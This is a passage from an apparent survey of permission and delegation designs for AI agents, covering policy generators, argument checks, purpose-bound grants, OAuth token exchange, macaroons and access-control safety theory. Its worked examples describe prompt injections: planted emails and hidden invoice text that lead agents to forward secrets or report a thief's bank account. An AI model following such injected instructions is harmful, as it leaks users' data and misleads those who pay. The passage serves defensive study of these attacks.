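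*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system in which a model writes a policy for each task. The model is given the user's request and details the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names, but not the text of any email, so it is hard for an outsider's message to influence the policy. For example, if Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy lets it send email as Alice to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids it from deleting anything. Each rule comes with an explanation that a person can read.

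The rules still need checking. In that example, the explanation limits recipients to colleagues on the work email list, but the printed rule accepts any address containing "@work.com", including bob@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different domain. Someone who read only the explanation before approving the policy would miss this.

With Conseca, an agent completed 12 of 20 tasks on average, compared with 14 without any policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. The test was small, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves. Conseca also has trouble with requests such as "do what my manager's email asks", because the policy-writing model cannot read the email.

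*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If a new policy P′ satisfies A(P′) ⊆ A(P), it only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, makes the comparison, so a model that has read a malicious email cannot widen its own policy without approval.

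On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Every requested expansion of permissions was approved in this experiment, so the approval step did not contribute to the result. The first policy alone, written before the agent had read anything from outside, reduced the rate to 2.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent to loosen its policy during an update. Requiring approval prevents this only if the approver can recognize a bad request. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed approval, few enough that a person could probably review them with some care.

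*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) puts tighter limits on arguments. A model given only the request and trusted tool descriptions lists the calls a task needs, with a budget for actions that change something. A sensitive argument must match a value in the request or a trusted record, or come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool. If a user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, the account must come from that bill. A payment to an account from some other email fails, even if the amount and the tool are correct.

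ToolFence can also add permissions that the first plan left out. Suppose the assistant tries to read Thursday's late invoice. ToolFence refuses the call and records it, with its exact arguments, as a pending request. A separate model then decides whether the task needs the call. If that model approves, the system adds a permission for this task with its own budget. The assistant must then propose the call again, and the call must pass the usual checks. Text in an invoice can lead the assistant to make a request, but it can't approve that request.

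Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using the model Llama 3.3 70B and a mixture of planted instructions and poisoned memories:

| Version | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% |
| Full ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% |
| Without argument checks | 45.0% | 24.0% |
| Without added permissions | 35.8% | 4.8% |

Beyond checking the tool, ToolFence gets most of its added protection from checking the arguments. Added permissions make the agent more useful and let through few extra attacks here. They are riskier when an attacker spreads instructions over several records, making a harmful step look like a necessary part of the work. On a benchmark of such long attacks, 38.3% still succeeded against the same model, down from 82.1% without a defence. Li and colleagues report that the reviewing model sometimes approved permissions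 that were too broad.

Another of their tests supports having several fields in a grant. Checking the tool name stopped only 31 of 285 unauthorized proposals. Checking the source of the arguments stopped 23 more, the stage of the task 113 more, and the budget another 113. Each field caught proposals that the others missed, and none of the checks blocked any of the 227 legitimate proposals. These numbers don't show which mistakes are common, because the researchers added wrong-stage and repeated-use proposals on purpose.

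### DelegateGuard's purpose-bound grants

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) also tracks the kind of data an agent is moving and where that data is going. Each grant is a tuple G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩. It records the holder h, the purpose p, the permitted data labels L, operations O and sinks S, how many more times agents may pass the permission on (d), and whether someone has revoked it (r). The software that fetches the data attaches the labels, such as "confidential contract clause".

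A monitor outside the model checks every action. The holder must match, the stated purpose must fall within p, the operation must be in O, the labels must all be in L and the sink must be in S. The grant and all the grants it came from must still be active. If an agent formatting a contract summary reads a hidden instruction to send the confidential clauses to an outside address and tries to follow it, the monitor blocks the transfer because S contains only the reply to the user.

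The accountant's grant would mostly fit this format, but DelegateGuard has no budget, so it would let the assistant send the manager a hundred emails. The implementation also has no expiry time. As with an OAuth object, a grant allows every combination of the values in its sets, so the accountant would still need three grants.

Tran-Truong and colleagues first tested DelegateGuard on 45 attacks and 45 legitimate actions, and it handled all 90 correctly. Every attack attempted something outside an active grant, so this mainly shows that the code implements its rules correctly. The rules were needed because two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases. In longer conversations with one of these models, DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked tasks that leaked data from 38 to 9 out of 45.

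In a related set of scripted workflows, leaks were just as rare with a plain list of permitted sinks as with DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, where an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted sink.

The results depend heavily on the first grant. When the researchers added one outside address for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they made the purpose too broad, no attack succeeded, but the monitor blocked all the legitimate actions. In these tests, the sinks, labels and operations provided most of the protection, and the purpose field added little. This is a good reason to write the accountant's purpose as concrete limits instead of relying on a stated purpose.

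### Permitted requests that serve the wrong purpose

Suppose one of the March invoices contains hidden text telling the assistant to report a new bank account for the supplier. The assistant includes the false account number in its summary, which it sends to the manager in one plain-text email before Friday. The email satisfies every condition in the grant, but the manager may now pay a thief. Bucci calls this threat "the valid request made for an invalid reason".

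Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a version of this limit for data leaks. A monitor that ignores a message's content and size can't allow a harmless message and block a secret one if both have the same holder, purpose, operation, labels and sink. If an outsider can see a permitted sink, secrets can therefore leak through it. All nine leaks in their conversation test happened this way, through public comments on code that the task required the agent to write.

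Checking the content of messages can prevent leaks, but it can also block legitimate work. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried a monitor that stopped any message containing the secret data. It prevented every leak, but agents completed only 20% of the legitimate tasks, because most of those tasks involved sending the same data to someone entitled to it.

Tracing where a value came from, as ToolFence does, would help if the accountant's grant allowed bank details only from the office's supplier records. Tracing fails when the trusted source is wrong. Five of the 285 unauthorized proposals in ToolFence's test passed every check, all in one task where the user's own request presented the attacker's account as belonging to a "new landlord".

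Silverlock would make the agent's permissions harder to misuse. In Cloudflare's example, a finance agent has permission to contact a payment processor's support desk. When the agent requests protected data, the system removes that permission before the model sees the data, so a hidden instruction to attach account records to a support case fails. The agent's final report can contain only a status and numerical totals, with no free text. The same restriction on the accountant's summary would keep out the false bank details, but also any useful comment on a disputed invoice. Silverlock describes a design without reporting test results, and notes that data could still leak through a compromised destination or a report format that allows too much.

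Bucci wants systems to check, when an agent acts, whether the person behind the task still wants it done and can still approve or cancel it. Current standards have no agreed way to record this. Such a check could stop the assistant after the accountant had cancelled the job or fallen seriously ill. It would not catch the false bank account, because the accountant still wants the summary to go out. The accountant could catch it by comparing the account number with the supplier's earlier invoices, and has time to do so with only one email a month.

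## Passing permissions to sub-agents

The accountant's grant lets the assistant pass one of its three permissions, reading the supplier invoices, to a single sub-agent. The assistant must give the sub-agent a credential that the mail service will accept. The kind of credential determines how much damage a hijacked sub-agent can do and whether the service can tell who is calling.

### Impersonation and delegation

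The quickest method is to give the sub-agent the assistant's own token. The sub-agent can then do everything the token allows, and the mail service cannot distinguish its requests from the assistant's. A safer method is to exchange the token for a new one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines a request for this. The assistant sends the authorization server a `subject_token`, which represents the person the work is for. It can also send an `actor_token`, which represents the party that will do the work, and name the service and scope it wants. The server checks these and returns a new token.

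Under *impersonation*, the new token names only the accountant, and the mail service can't distinguish the sub-agent from the accountant. The token can still have a narrow scope or a short life. Under *delegation*, which has a narrower meaning in this standard than elsewhere, the token names both the accountant and the program acting for the accountant. Decoded, a delegation token for the sub-agent might look like this:

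```
{
  "iss": "https://login.mail.example",
  "aud": "https://mail.example",
  "sub": "accountant@office.example",
  "scope": "supplier-invoices.read",
  "exp": 1775152800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-extractor",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field holds the subject, here the accountant. The outer `act` field names the current actor, the sub-agent, and the `act` field nested inside it names the assistant, which acted earlier. The expiry time, given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 6 pm UTC on Thursday, April 2, 2026, a day before the assistant's own permission ends. The scope name is invented.

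The difference between impersonation and delegation matters most after something goes wrong. If the sub-agent opened a salary letter while impersonating the accountant, the mail service's log would list the accountant as the reader. With delegation, the log could list the sub-agent as the reader, acting for the accountant.

### What the standard leaves to the issuer

The authorization server decides whether the new token names an actor and whether it has a narrower scope, which the standard allows but does not require. Each service defines its own scope names. A request that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service, so an assistant that requests "read" and "write" for both the mailbox and the spreadsheet is asking for permission to change the mail, even if it only needs to change the spreadsheet.

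The server can accept exchange requests from programs that do not identify themselves, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for other tokens. They leave the old and new tokens largely independent after the exchange. Renewing the old token does not extend the new one, and each implementation decides whether revoking the old token also ends the new one.

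Under the standard, the nested names are for information only, and a service should base its decision on the subject and the current actor. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026) that the standard has no common rules for building, preserving or checking the list of names. If A calls B, B calls C and C calls D, every exchange can be valid even if D never learns about A.

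Their proposal offers two kinds of chain. In a declared chain, the authorization server attests to the list of actors. In a verified chain, each actor also signs its own step, so an auditor can later check who took part. The server may hide some actors from an outside service, but that service then can't make decisions that depend on them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a related gap in OAuth, whose token types have no consistent way to represent an actor. Both documents are drafts, so an office that needs a reliable chain today has to agree on the details with every service it uses.

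*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the accountant's own signature. The design uses one token that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both. The user signs the delegation token, which states the agent's limits and when the delegation expires. A service that trusts the sign-in provider can then check that the user gave the agent those permissions.

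South and colleagues' method of passing limits between agents is less secure. In their example, a project-management agent sends an accounting agent a request along with a plain-English description of what it may do. The accounting agent replies with a structured version, such as read-only access to certain columns of a table of transactions. An auditor can inspect this reply, but it restricts the accounting agent only if software outside the model enforces it. South and colleagues consider natural language too unreliable to be the only means of enforcing a policy.

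### The attenuation rule and shared budgets

*Attenuation* means passing on a permission with limits added and none removed. Let A be the set of operation-and-resource pairs that a parent agent may use, and let e be the time when that permission expires. If the parent gives a child agent the set A′ with expiry time e′, attenuation requires A′ ⊆ A and e′ ≤ e. If every step in a delegation chain meets these conditions, the last agent cannot have more permission than the first.

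The rule compares pairs of operations and resources because separate lists would permit every listed operation on every listed resource, as they do in an OAuth object. A sub-agent could then change the invoices.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, applies least privilege to each sub-agent. It also suggests "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others. If an agent is good at using a tool but a poor judge of whether another agent should have it, the framework would have an outside verifier approve the transfer.

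Budgets need another rule because they add up across sub-agents. Suppose an agent with $100 to spend starts two sub-agents and gives each of them $100. Neither has a larger budget than its parent, so both grants pass the attenuation check, but together the two can spend $200. If each of them starts two more sub-agents on the same terms, those four can spend $400. Expiry dates don't add up this way, since two tokens that expire on Friday are both useless on Saturday.

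The sum needs a limit as well. If the parent has a budget b, has already spent s, and gives its children b₁ to bₙ, then

s + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ b

A parent agent could divide its budget among its sub-agents in advance, but one might run out while another has money left. Alternatively, all the agents could draw on a single balance kept by the payment service. The service would have to check the balance and subtract the payment in one step. Otherwise, two sub-agents could both see $100 available and each spend $80.

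Tomašev and colleagues describe signed payment mandates as a cap on what a delegated task can cost. For a group of agents, the cap holds only if all their payments count against the same mandate. Likewise, the accountant's limit of 200 messages holds only if all the agents' messages count toward the same total. If the assistant replaces a crashed sub-agent, the new one should continue the old count.

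### A macaroon for the invoices

With token exchange, the assistant has to ask the authorization server for every narrower token. A *macaroon*, a token format that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, lets the holder add limits without asking anyone. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short string called a signature. Anyone with the key can recompute a message's signature, but they can't feasibly work out the key from the signature.

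Suppose the office has put a checking program in front of the mail service. The program keeps the broad OAuth token to itself, along with a secret key K. On Wednesday it creates a macaroon for the assistant:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant 417")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read messages in supplier-invoices")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "received in March")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "before Friday 18:00")
```

Each signature serves as the key for the next. The assistant receives the grant number, the three conditions and s3, but not K or the earlier signatures. Before passing the macaroon to the sub-agent, the assistant adds an earlier deadline:

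```
s4 = HMAC(s3, "before Thursday 18:00")
```

The sub-agent receives the grant number, all four conditions and s4. When it requests a message, it sends these to the checking program, which recomputes the whole series from K. If the result matches s4 and the request meets every condition, the program fetches the message.

Suppose the sub-agent wants to keep reading on Friday and deletes the Thursday condition. The checking program then computes only as far as s3, which doesn't match the s4 it received. The sub-agent would need to send s3, but s3 was the key that produced s4, so the sub-agent can't recover it. Changing "Thursday" to "Saturday" fails for the same reason. The sub-agent can add a condition, because it has s4 and can use it as the next key. But adding "before Saturday 18:00" wouldn't extend its access, since the Thursday condition still applies.

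This protection depends on the assistant not sharing s3. As Surapani and colleagues note, it also depends on the checking program being able to evaluate every condition. If the assistant added "only messages about paper supplies" and the program had no way to check that, the program would have to refuse the request, because ignoring the condition would give the sub-agent more access than the assistant intended.

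A macaroon doesn't record how many times it has been used, so a condition such as "at most 200 messages" works only if the checking program keeps the count. The program could store the count under the grant number, which every copy of the macaroon carries. The assistant and all its sub-agents would then share a single limit of 200 messages.

### Biscuit and tokens tied to their holder

Checking a macaroon requires the key K, which is also enough to create new macaroons without any conditions. One office program can keep K, but the office couldn't safely share it with an outside bookkeeping service. *Biscuit*, an open-source token format, solves this with public-key signatures, which a service can check without being able to produce them.

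A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks. The issuer signs the first block with its private key and includes a new public key in it. The holder receives the matching private key and can sign a further block of conditions with it, which contains another public key for the next holder. The next holder cannot remove a block without a private key that the previous holder did not pass on. Any service with the issuer's public key can verify the whole series, but a service that never contacts the issuer needs some other way to learn of a revocation.

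Tomašev and colleagues propose agent tokens based on either format. Their example token only lets an agent read one project's folder on a Google Drive server, and each agent in the chain could add further restrictions. They sketch the design but don't implement it, and they note that someone should still manage the permissions directly at the service.

By default, macaroons and Biscuits are bearer tokens. A *sender-constrained token*, by contrast, works only for a program that can prove it has a particular private key. OAuth has two common ways to do this. With mutual TLS, the program proves it has the key when it connects, and the token identifies the program's certificate. With DPoP, the program signs a small proof for each request.

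A thief who finds a sender-constrained token in a log file can't use it without the key. The protection is weaker against an intruder on the machine that holds both the token and the key. At Context.ai, for instance, the intruder was inside the environment where the company kept its users' tokens, and might have been able to use the keys there too.

An agent also can't simply hand such a token to a sub-agent, because the sub-agent has a different key. The issuer has to create a new token tied to the sub-agent, which lets the issuer refuse or record the transfer.

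### Delegation Without Trust

In *Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi say that an agent should be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it, even if an attacker has complete control over its model's outputs. They consider four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injected instruction that makes an agent use permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access.

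They compared the default settings of three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorization rules of MCP. They ran only LangGraph, replacing the model with a script so that the test would measure only the permission checks. They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 28, 2026 specification for MCP.

By default, the three frameworks do not stop any of the four attacks. None is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks. MCP partly limits token theft, because each token is valid only for a particular server. Dantuluri and Sundi cite an independent audit that similarly found that LangGraph does not, by default, check the arguments of a model's tool calls against a permission.

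They also derived eight requirements and rated the frameworks and nine existing standards against them. The table shows the frameworks, MCP and three of the other standards. SPIFFE, in the last column, gives running programs short-lived cryptographic identities.

| Requirement | Three frameworks | MCP | Token exchange | Macaroons | SPIFFE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace each grant to a person | no | partly | yes | yes | partly |
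| Only narrow permissions when passing them on | no | no | partly | yes | no |
| Tie credentials to their holder | no | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Keep credentials short-lived | no | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Replace keys automatically | no | partly | no | no | yes |
| Spread revocations promptly | no | partly | no | partly | partly |
| Keep a tamper-evident log | no | no | partly | no | no |
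| Decide outside the model | no | partly | no | yes | no |

These ratings are judgments that Dantuluri and Sundi invite readers to question, and their two tables are inconsistent about MCP. In the comparison of frameworks, MCP partly provides key replacement and revocation but has no log. In the comparison of standards, it partly provides a log but neither key replacement nor revocation. Regardless of those entries, no single standard meets all eight requirements, and Dantuluri and Sundi found no agreed way to combine the standards for agents that delegate to other agents.

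The paper's own combination is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. To delegate a subtask, an agent asks the broker for a new token. The broker limits the token to that subtask, makes it expire soon and ties it to the sub-agent's identity. Only the agent a token belongs to may delegate it further. The broker checks every tool call and records the delegation chain in a log. The tokens' signatures are similar to a macaroon's, but because the broker issues every token, an agent can't narrow one and pass it on without the broker.

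In the main experiment, Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegation scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average with the broker, compared with all 8,100 every time with an ordinary bearer token.

The contrast is less informative than it looks because the baseline can reach everything by design. Its single token covers the whole environment, agents pass it on unchanged, and the only check on an action is the model, which the attacker controls. The figure of 1.5 is just the average task size in the simulation. The experiment confirms that the broker enforces the grants it receives but can't show how narrow people would make those grants in a real office.

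The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, including attempts to remove a condition, widen a scope and use an expired token. In another test, it rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, as a working signature check should. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi had stated in advance that their design relies on nobody being able to do this, so the system that issues the identities needs as much protection as the broker.

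Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. The researchers have not released the broker's code, and they have not yet tested the broker with a live model or built it into any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield.

### Signed chains and delegation graphs

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, let agents sign their own delegations. A policy engine first issues a short-lived token for one kind of action on one resource. A supervisor agent can then sign a child token for a worker if the policy allows that type of agent to delegate to the other. If the parent has action a, resource r, budget b, expiry e and remaining delegation depth d, the child's values must satisfy

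a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The depth falls at every step, so the chain has to end. When the worker calls a tool, a gateway follows the chain from the worker's token back to the policy engine. At each step it checks the signature, the limits and whether anyone has revoked the token. It repeats these checks on every call. Checking a three-level chain took about 151 microseconds.

Because the action and resource must stay the same, a supervisor with permission to read a folder can't delegate permission to read just one file in it. The worker would need a separate token from the policy engine. The rule also compares each child only with its parent and doesn't limit the children's combined budgets, so it would accept the two sub-agents with $100 each.

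In controlled scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated permissions or reuse them in unrelated sessions. Its larger results come from the AgentDojo tasks, which involve a single agent and so test checks other than those on delegation. On these tasks, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 33.23% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 45.63% to 5.09% for GPT-4o. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies for these tasks themselves before running the tests.

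Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep delegations out of the tokens and store them in a graph that the system consults on each request. They distinguish six types:

| Type | What the delegate may do |
| --- | --- |
| Full | anything the delegator may do |
| Scoped | some of the delegator's actions, or use some of the resources |
| Conditional | act only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company network |
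| Depth-bounded | pass the permission on a limited number of times |
| Temporal | act only during a certain period |
| Group | act only if enough people have approved |

The accountant's grant is scoped, temporal and depth-bounded. AgentCap covers those three types, but under its rule a delegation can't narrow the scope further. Full delegation gives nearly the same permissions as impersonation, although the graph still records which agent is acting. Ibrahim and Li omit depth limits from their basic model but describe how to add them for a small fixed number of steps.

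Ibrahim and Li prove that their system allows an agent to use a resource only if three conditions hold. A person must have permission to use the resource, an unbroken series of valid delegations must lead from that person to the agent, and the agent must have an active session in the right part of the organization.

Ibrahim and Li's proof does not show that permissions get narrower as agents pass them on. In one of their examples, a planning agent lets one sub-agent read design documents and another change code, so a malicious instruction in a document should not be able to make the reading agent change the code. But the rules as printed derive permission to view and to edit from the same delegation relation. To keep the reading agent from editing, someone has to add a condition or put the code in a different part of the organization. Ibrahim and Li leave such decisions to the policy designer.

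Storing delegations in a graph makes them easy to change while agents are working, but each check takes longer than verifying a signature. In synthetic models based on Google Drive and Slack, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds even with nearly 800,000 relations. Adding the agent rules made checks take up to 2.2 times as long on average, because some checks in the large models were slow.

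The accountant's office could use any of these designs. They differ mainly in who can pass a permission on and how much can change when that happens:

| Design | Who creates the narrower grant | What can become narrower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macaroon or Biscuit | any holder | anything the checking service understands |
| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | the broker, when the holder asks | tools, resources and lifetime |
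| AgentCap | the holder, if the policy allows it | budget, lifetime and depth |
| Delegation graph | a user or agent, through a trusted program | whatever the policy designer has defined |

A macaroon suits an office with one checking program and one sub-agent. If sub-agents belong to other companies, a broker or a verified chain gives better evidence of who received which permissions, but those companies have to support it.

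### Where attenuation stops helping

The rule A′ ⊆ A assumes that someone can tell whether one permission lies within another. That is easy for two folders in the same mailbox. It is harder when the assistant delegates to an agent at the supplier's portal, where the only scope is "documents". If the portal also counts contracts or credit notes as documents, that scope is broader than permission to read March invoices. The portal may have no scope that matches the accountant's permission.

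Ibrahim and Li conclude that each field has to define its own ordering of scopes, and Surapani and colleagues list translating scopes between organizations as an unsolved problem. AgentCap avoids comparing scopes by requiring the action and resource to stay identical. A macaroon avoids it by requiring a request to satisfy every condition, so each new condition can only narrow the permission. Neither method helps at a service that can't interpret the original limits, so the office and the portal would have to agree on how their permissions correspond.

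Agents can also share access without passing on a token. The accountant's grant does not allow the assistant to pass on its permission to send email. But if the sub-agent asks the assistant to include a sentence in the summary and the assistant does so, the sub-agent has sent a message to the manager. A delegation depth of zero does not prevent this, because the assistant sends the email with its own valid token. Two agents can pool separate permissions in the same way. AgentCap stops an agent outside the chain from using a token, but not from asking the token's holder to act on its behalf.

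The problem also occurs when the sub-agent has its own permissions, as the finance sub-agent might in the invoice case from Surapani and colleagues. If it carries out the injected payment request with its own credential, there is no narrower token to check, because the first agent passed on only a task, without any permission. To prevent this, the payment service could require both the sub-agent's credential and proof that the user had authorized a payment. Surapani and colleagues favour checks that consider both the user and the agent, but note that services and identity providers would need common standards for such checks.

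An attacker can exploit even a correctly narrowed permission, as in the earlier case of the false bank account. Suresh and Gao therefore check whether a payment's recipient comes from a trusted source, much as ToolFence does. Some attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded because the policy did not cover the relevant argument or did not label its source field as untrusted.

The accountant's sub-agent could pass on the false account number even if it only had permission to read. South and colleagues also suggest a fixed output format, which would let the office accept only an invoice number, a date and an amount from the sub-agent. This would block account numbers and most hidden instructions, but a false amount would still fit the format.

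## Checking what separate permissions allow together

Attenuation only ensures that a new permission is no broader than the one it came from. Even if every agent narrows what it passes on, one permission may let an agent read confidential mail and another may let it send that mail out. Someone therefore has to work out what all the permissions in force allow together. A program can do this quickly for some systems, but no program can do it for every system.

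### The access matrix and the safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, started from an *access matrix*, a table of permissions like the accountant's. They added a precise account of how the table changes. A command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if so, carries out a fixed list of operations. It can enter or delete a right, create or destroy a principal, and create or destroy a resource. This command lets the owner of a file share it with a friend:

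```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not have it before. An analyst can ask this about one file, such as the salary letters, by making a small addition to the commands.

Almost every useful system fails this test, because owners are supposed to be able to share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted principals before running it. The accountant's office could remove the accountant and the manager, but it would have to leave the assistant in, because the assistant might follow an instruction in an invoice.

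A right counts as leaked even if the same command deletes it immediately. Harrison and colleagues use this to model indirect reading, in which one principal reads a file through another. The analysis would therefore detect the earlier case of Bob reading a file through Alice only if someone had written a command for it.

No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an endless tape. Each cell of the tape is represented by a principal that owns the next one. The symbol in a cell is represented by a right that its principal has over itself. The principal for the machine's current cell has another right over itself, which represents the machine's current state. Each command carries out one move, and creates a new principal when the machine needs more tape. The right that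 represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm that decided safety for every system could also predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The construction needs only commands that test for a few rights, add and delete rights, and create principals. An agent host does similar things when it starts sub-agents and changes their permissions. The answer changes if the commands are more limited:

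| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
| --- | --- |
| None | no |
| No command removes anything | no |
| Each command performs one operation | yes |
| No command creates anything | yes, but it may take exponential time |
| Take-grant rules only | yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

The second row comes from a 1978 result, summarized in Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The third row is of little practical use, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected a faulty assumption in the 1976 proof about how hard that case is.

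The result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular office is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it to a result about grammars. No algorithm can determine, for every grammar, whether it is ambiguous, but people have proved that the grammars of particular programming languages are unambiguous.

### The take-grant model

The *take-grant model* avoids the problem by fixing the rules in advance. Bishop, in *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a graph with an arrow from each principal to everything it has rights over. There are four rules for changing the rights:

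- A principal that may "take" from another can acquire any right the other has.
- A principal that may "grant" to another can give it any right it has itself.
- A principal can create something new and have any rights over it.
- A principal can give up its own rights.

To check whether the sub-agent could ever read the salary letters, a program first finds everyone who can read them now. It then looks for a chain of take and grant arrows between one of them and the sub-agent. If two principals cooperate, rights can pass along an arrow in either direction. A group of principals joined by such arrows is an "island", in which each can obtain any right that another has. Chains between islands pass through files or other passive resources, and their arrows must follow certain patterns. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) presented a fast method in the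 same year as the undecidability result. Bishop also shows that the running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

This test assumes that everyone on the chain cooperates, which is pessimistic about people but reasonable for agents that may follow instructions in any message. The model is too coarse to express the accountant's rule that the assistant may pass on the right to read but not the right to send, because a principal that can grant one of its rights can grant all of them.

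Bishop's version also tracks information flow. Under one of its rules, if y can read z and write to x, then x can learn what z contains. With the accountant's original OAuth grant, y is the assistant, z is the mailbox and x is anyone with an email address. The rule applies only if the assistant can both read the mailbox and send email, so neither permission is a problem alone.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

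*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states this as a theorem about agents. Its model has abilities, which the paper calls capabilities although they are not tokens, and rules for combining them. Under a rule (S, T), a system that has every ability in S also gets the abilities in T. The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), is A plus every ability the system can gain from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F, the set of forbidden abilities.

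The theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe. Spera proves it with three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f:

```
cl({u1})     = {u1}           safe
cl({u2})     = {u2}           safe
cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}    unsafe
```

An agent with u₁ passes a safety check, and so does an agent with u₂, but they reach f if they work together. This can't happen when every rule has only one precondition, because one of the agents could then reach f alone and would fail the check.

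The accountant's office gives a longer example. Suppose the sub-agent can read all the mail and call the office's internal services, and the assistant can email anyone. As before, an old message contains the key to the bookkeeping service, which stores the key to the payroll files. The office wants to keep payroll data from leaving, and an analyst has found four rules:

| Rule | Needs | Gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
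| 1 | all mail | bookkeeping key |
| 2 | bookkeeping key, office services | payroll key |
| 3 | payroll key, office services | payroll files |
| 4 | payroll files, email to anyone | payroll data outside the office |

The analyst computes the closure for each agent and then for both:

```
sub-agent:   all mail, office services
  rule 1     + bookkeeping key
  rule 2     + payroll key
  rule 3     + payroll files        (no further rule applies)

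assistant:   email to anyone        (no rule applies)

together:    all six abilities above
  rule 4     + payroll data outside the office
```

Each agent is safe alone, provided the office doesn't mind the sub-agent reaching the payroll files. If the office does mind, it should add those files to the forbidden set, and the sub-agent will then fail the safety check even when checked alone. Under the accountant's narrow grant, the sub-agent can read only the invoice folder, so rule 1 and the rules after it no longer apply.

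The calculation also assumes that whatever the sub-agent obtains can reach the assistant. If the sub-agent could return only an invoice number, a date and an amount, rule 4 would overstate the danger.

### What the theorem adds

The three-ability example is deliberately small, and Spera acknowledges that the idea is old. Logicians knew it from rules of the form "if p and q, then r", and security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. Bishop's rule about reading and writing already has two preconditions. The theorem contributes a short argument against approving a team of agents on the grounds that each member has passed its own review.

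Spera goes further and writes that better component design cannot fix the problem. This is true in that no check on one agent can establish that it is safe to combine with an unknown one. But the office can fix the problem in its own example by changing a single component, as the invoice-folder limit does.

Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from two benchmarks contained a step that depended on several abilities at once. An automatic rule identified these steps, and the same team processed both benchmarks. The figure suggests that combinations are common in ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

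Two of the paper's other claims are wrong. Spera claims that adding abilities brings diminishing returns, and uses this to justify choosing them one at a time. But in the paper's own example, adding either u₁ or u₂ to an empty set gains one ability, while adding both gains three. Spera also claims that it is computationally hard to tell whether a set of permissions is a *minimal unsafe set*, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any member is removed. A program needs only one closure for the whole set and one for each version with a member missing. For the office, four closures show that "all mail", "office services" and "email to anyone" form such a set, so withdrawing any one of them would protect the payroll data. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take a very long time, because there may be an enormous number of them.

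### The cost of finding the rules

Reviewing combinations by hand quickly becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. Forty tools form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples. At five minutes each, the pairs would take 65 hours to review and the triples more than 820.

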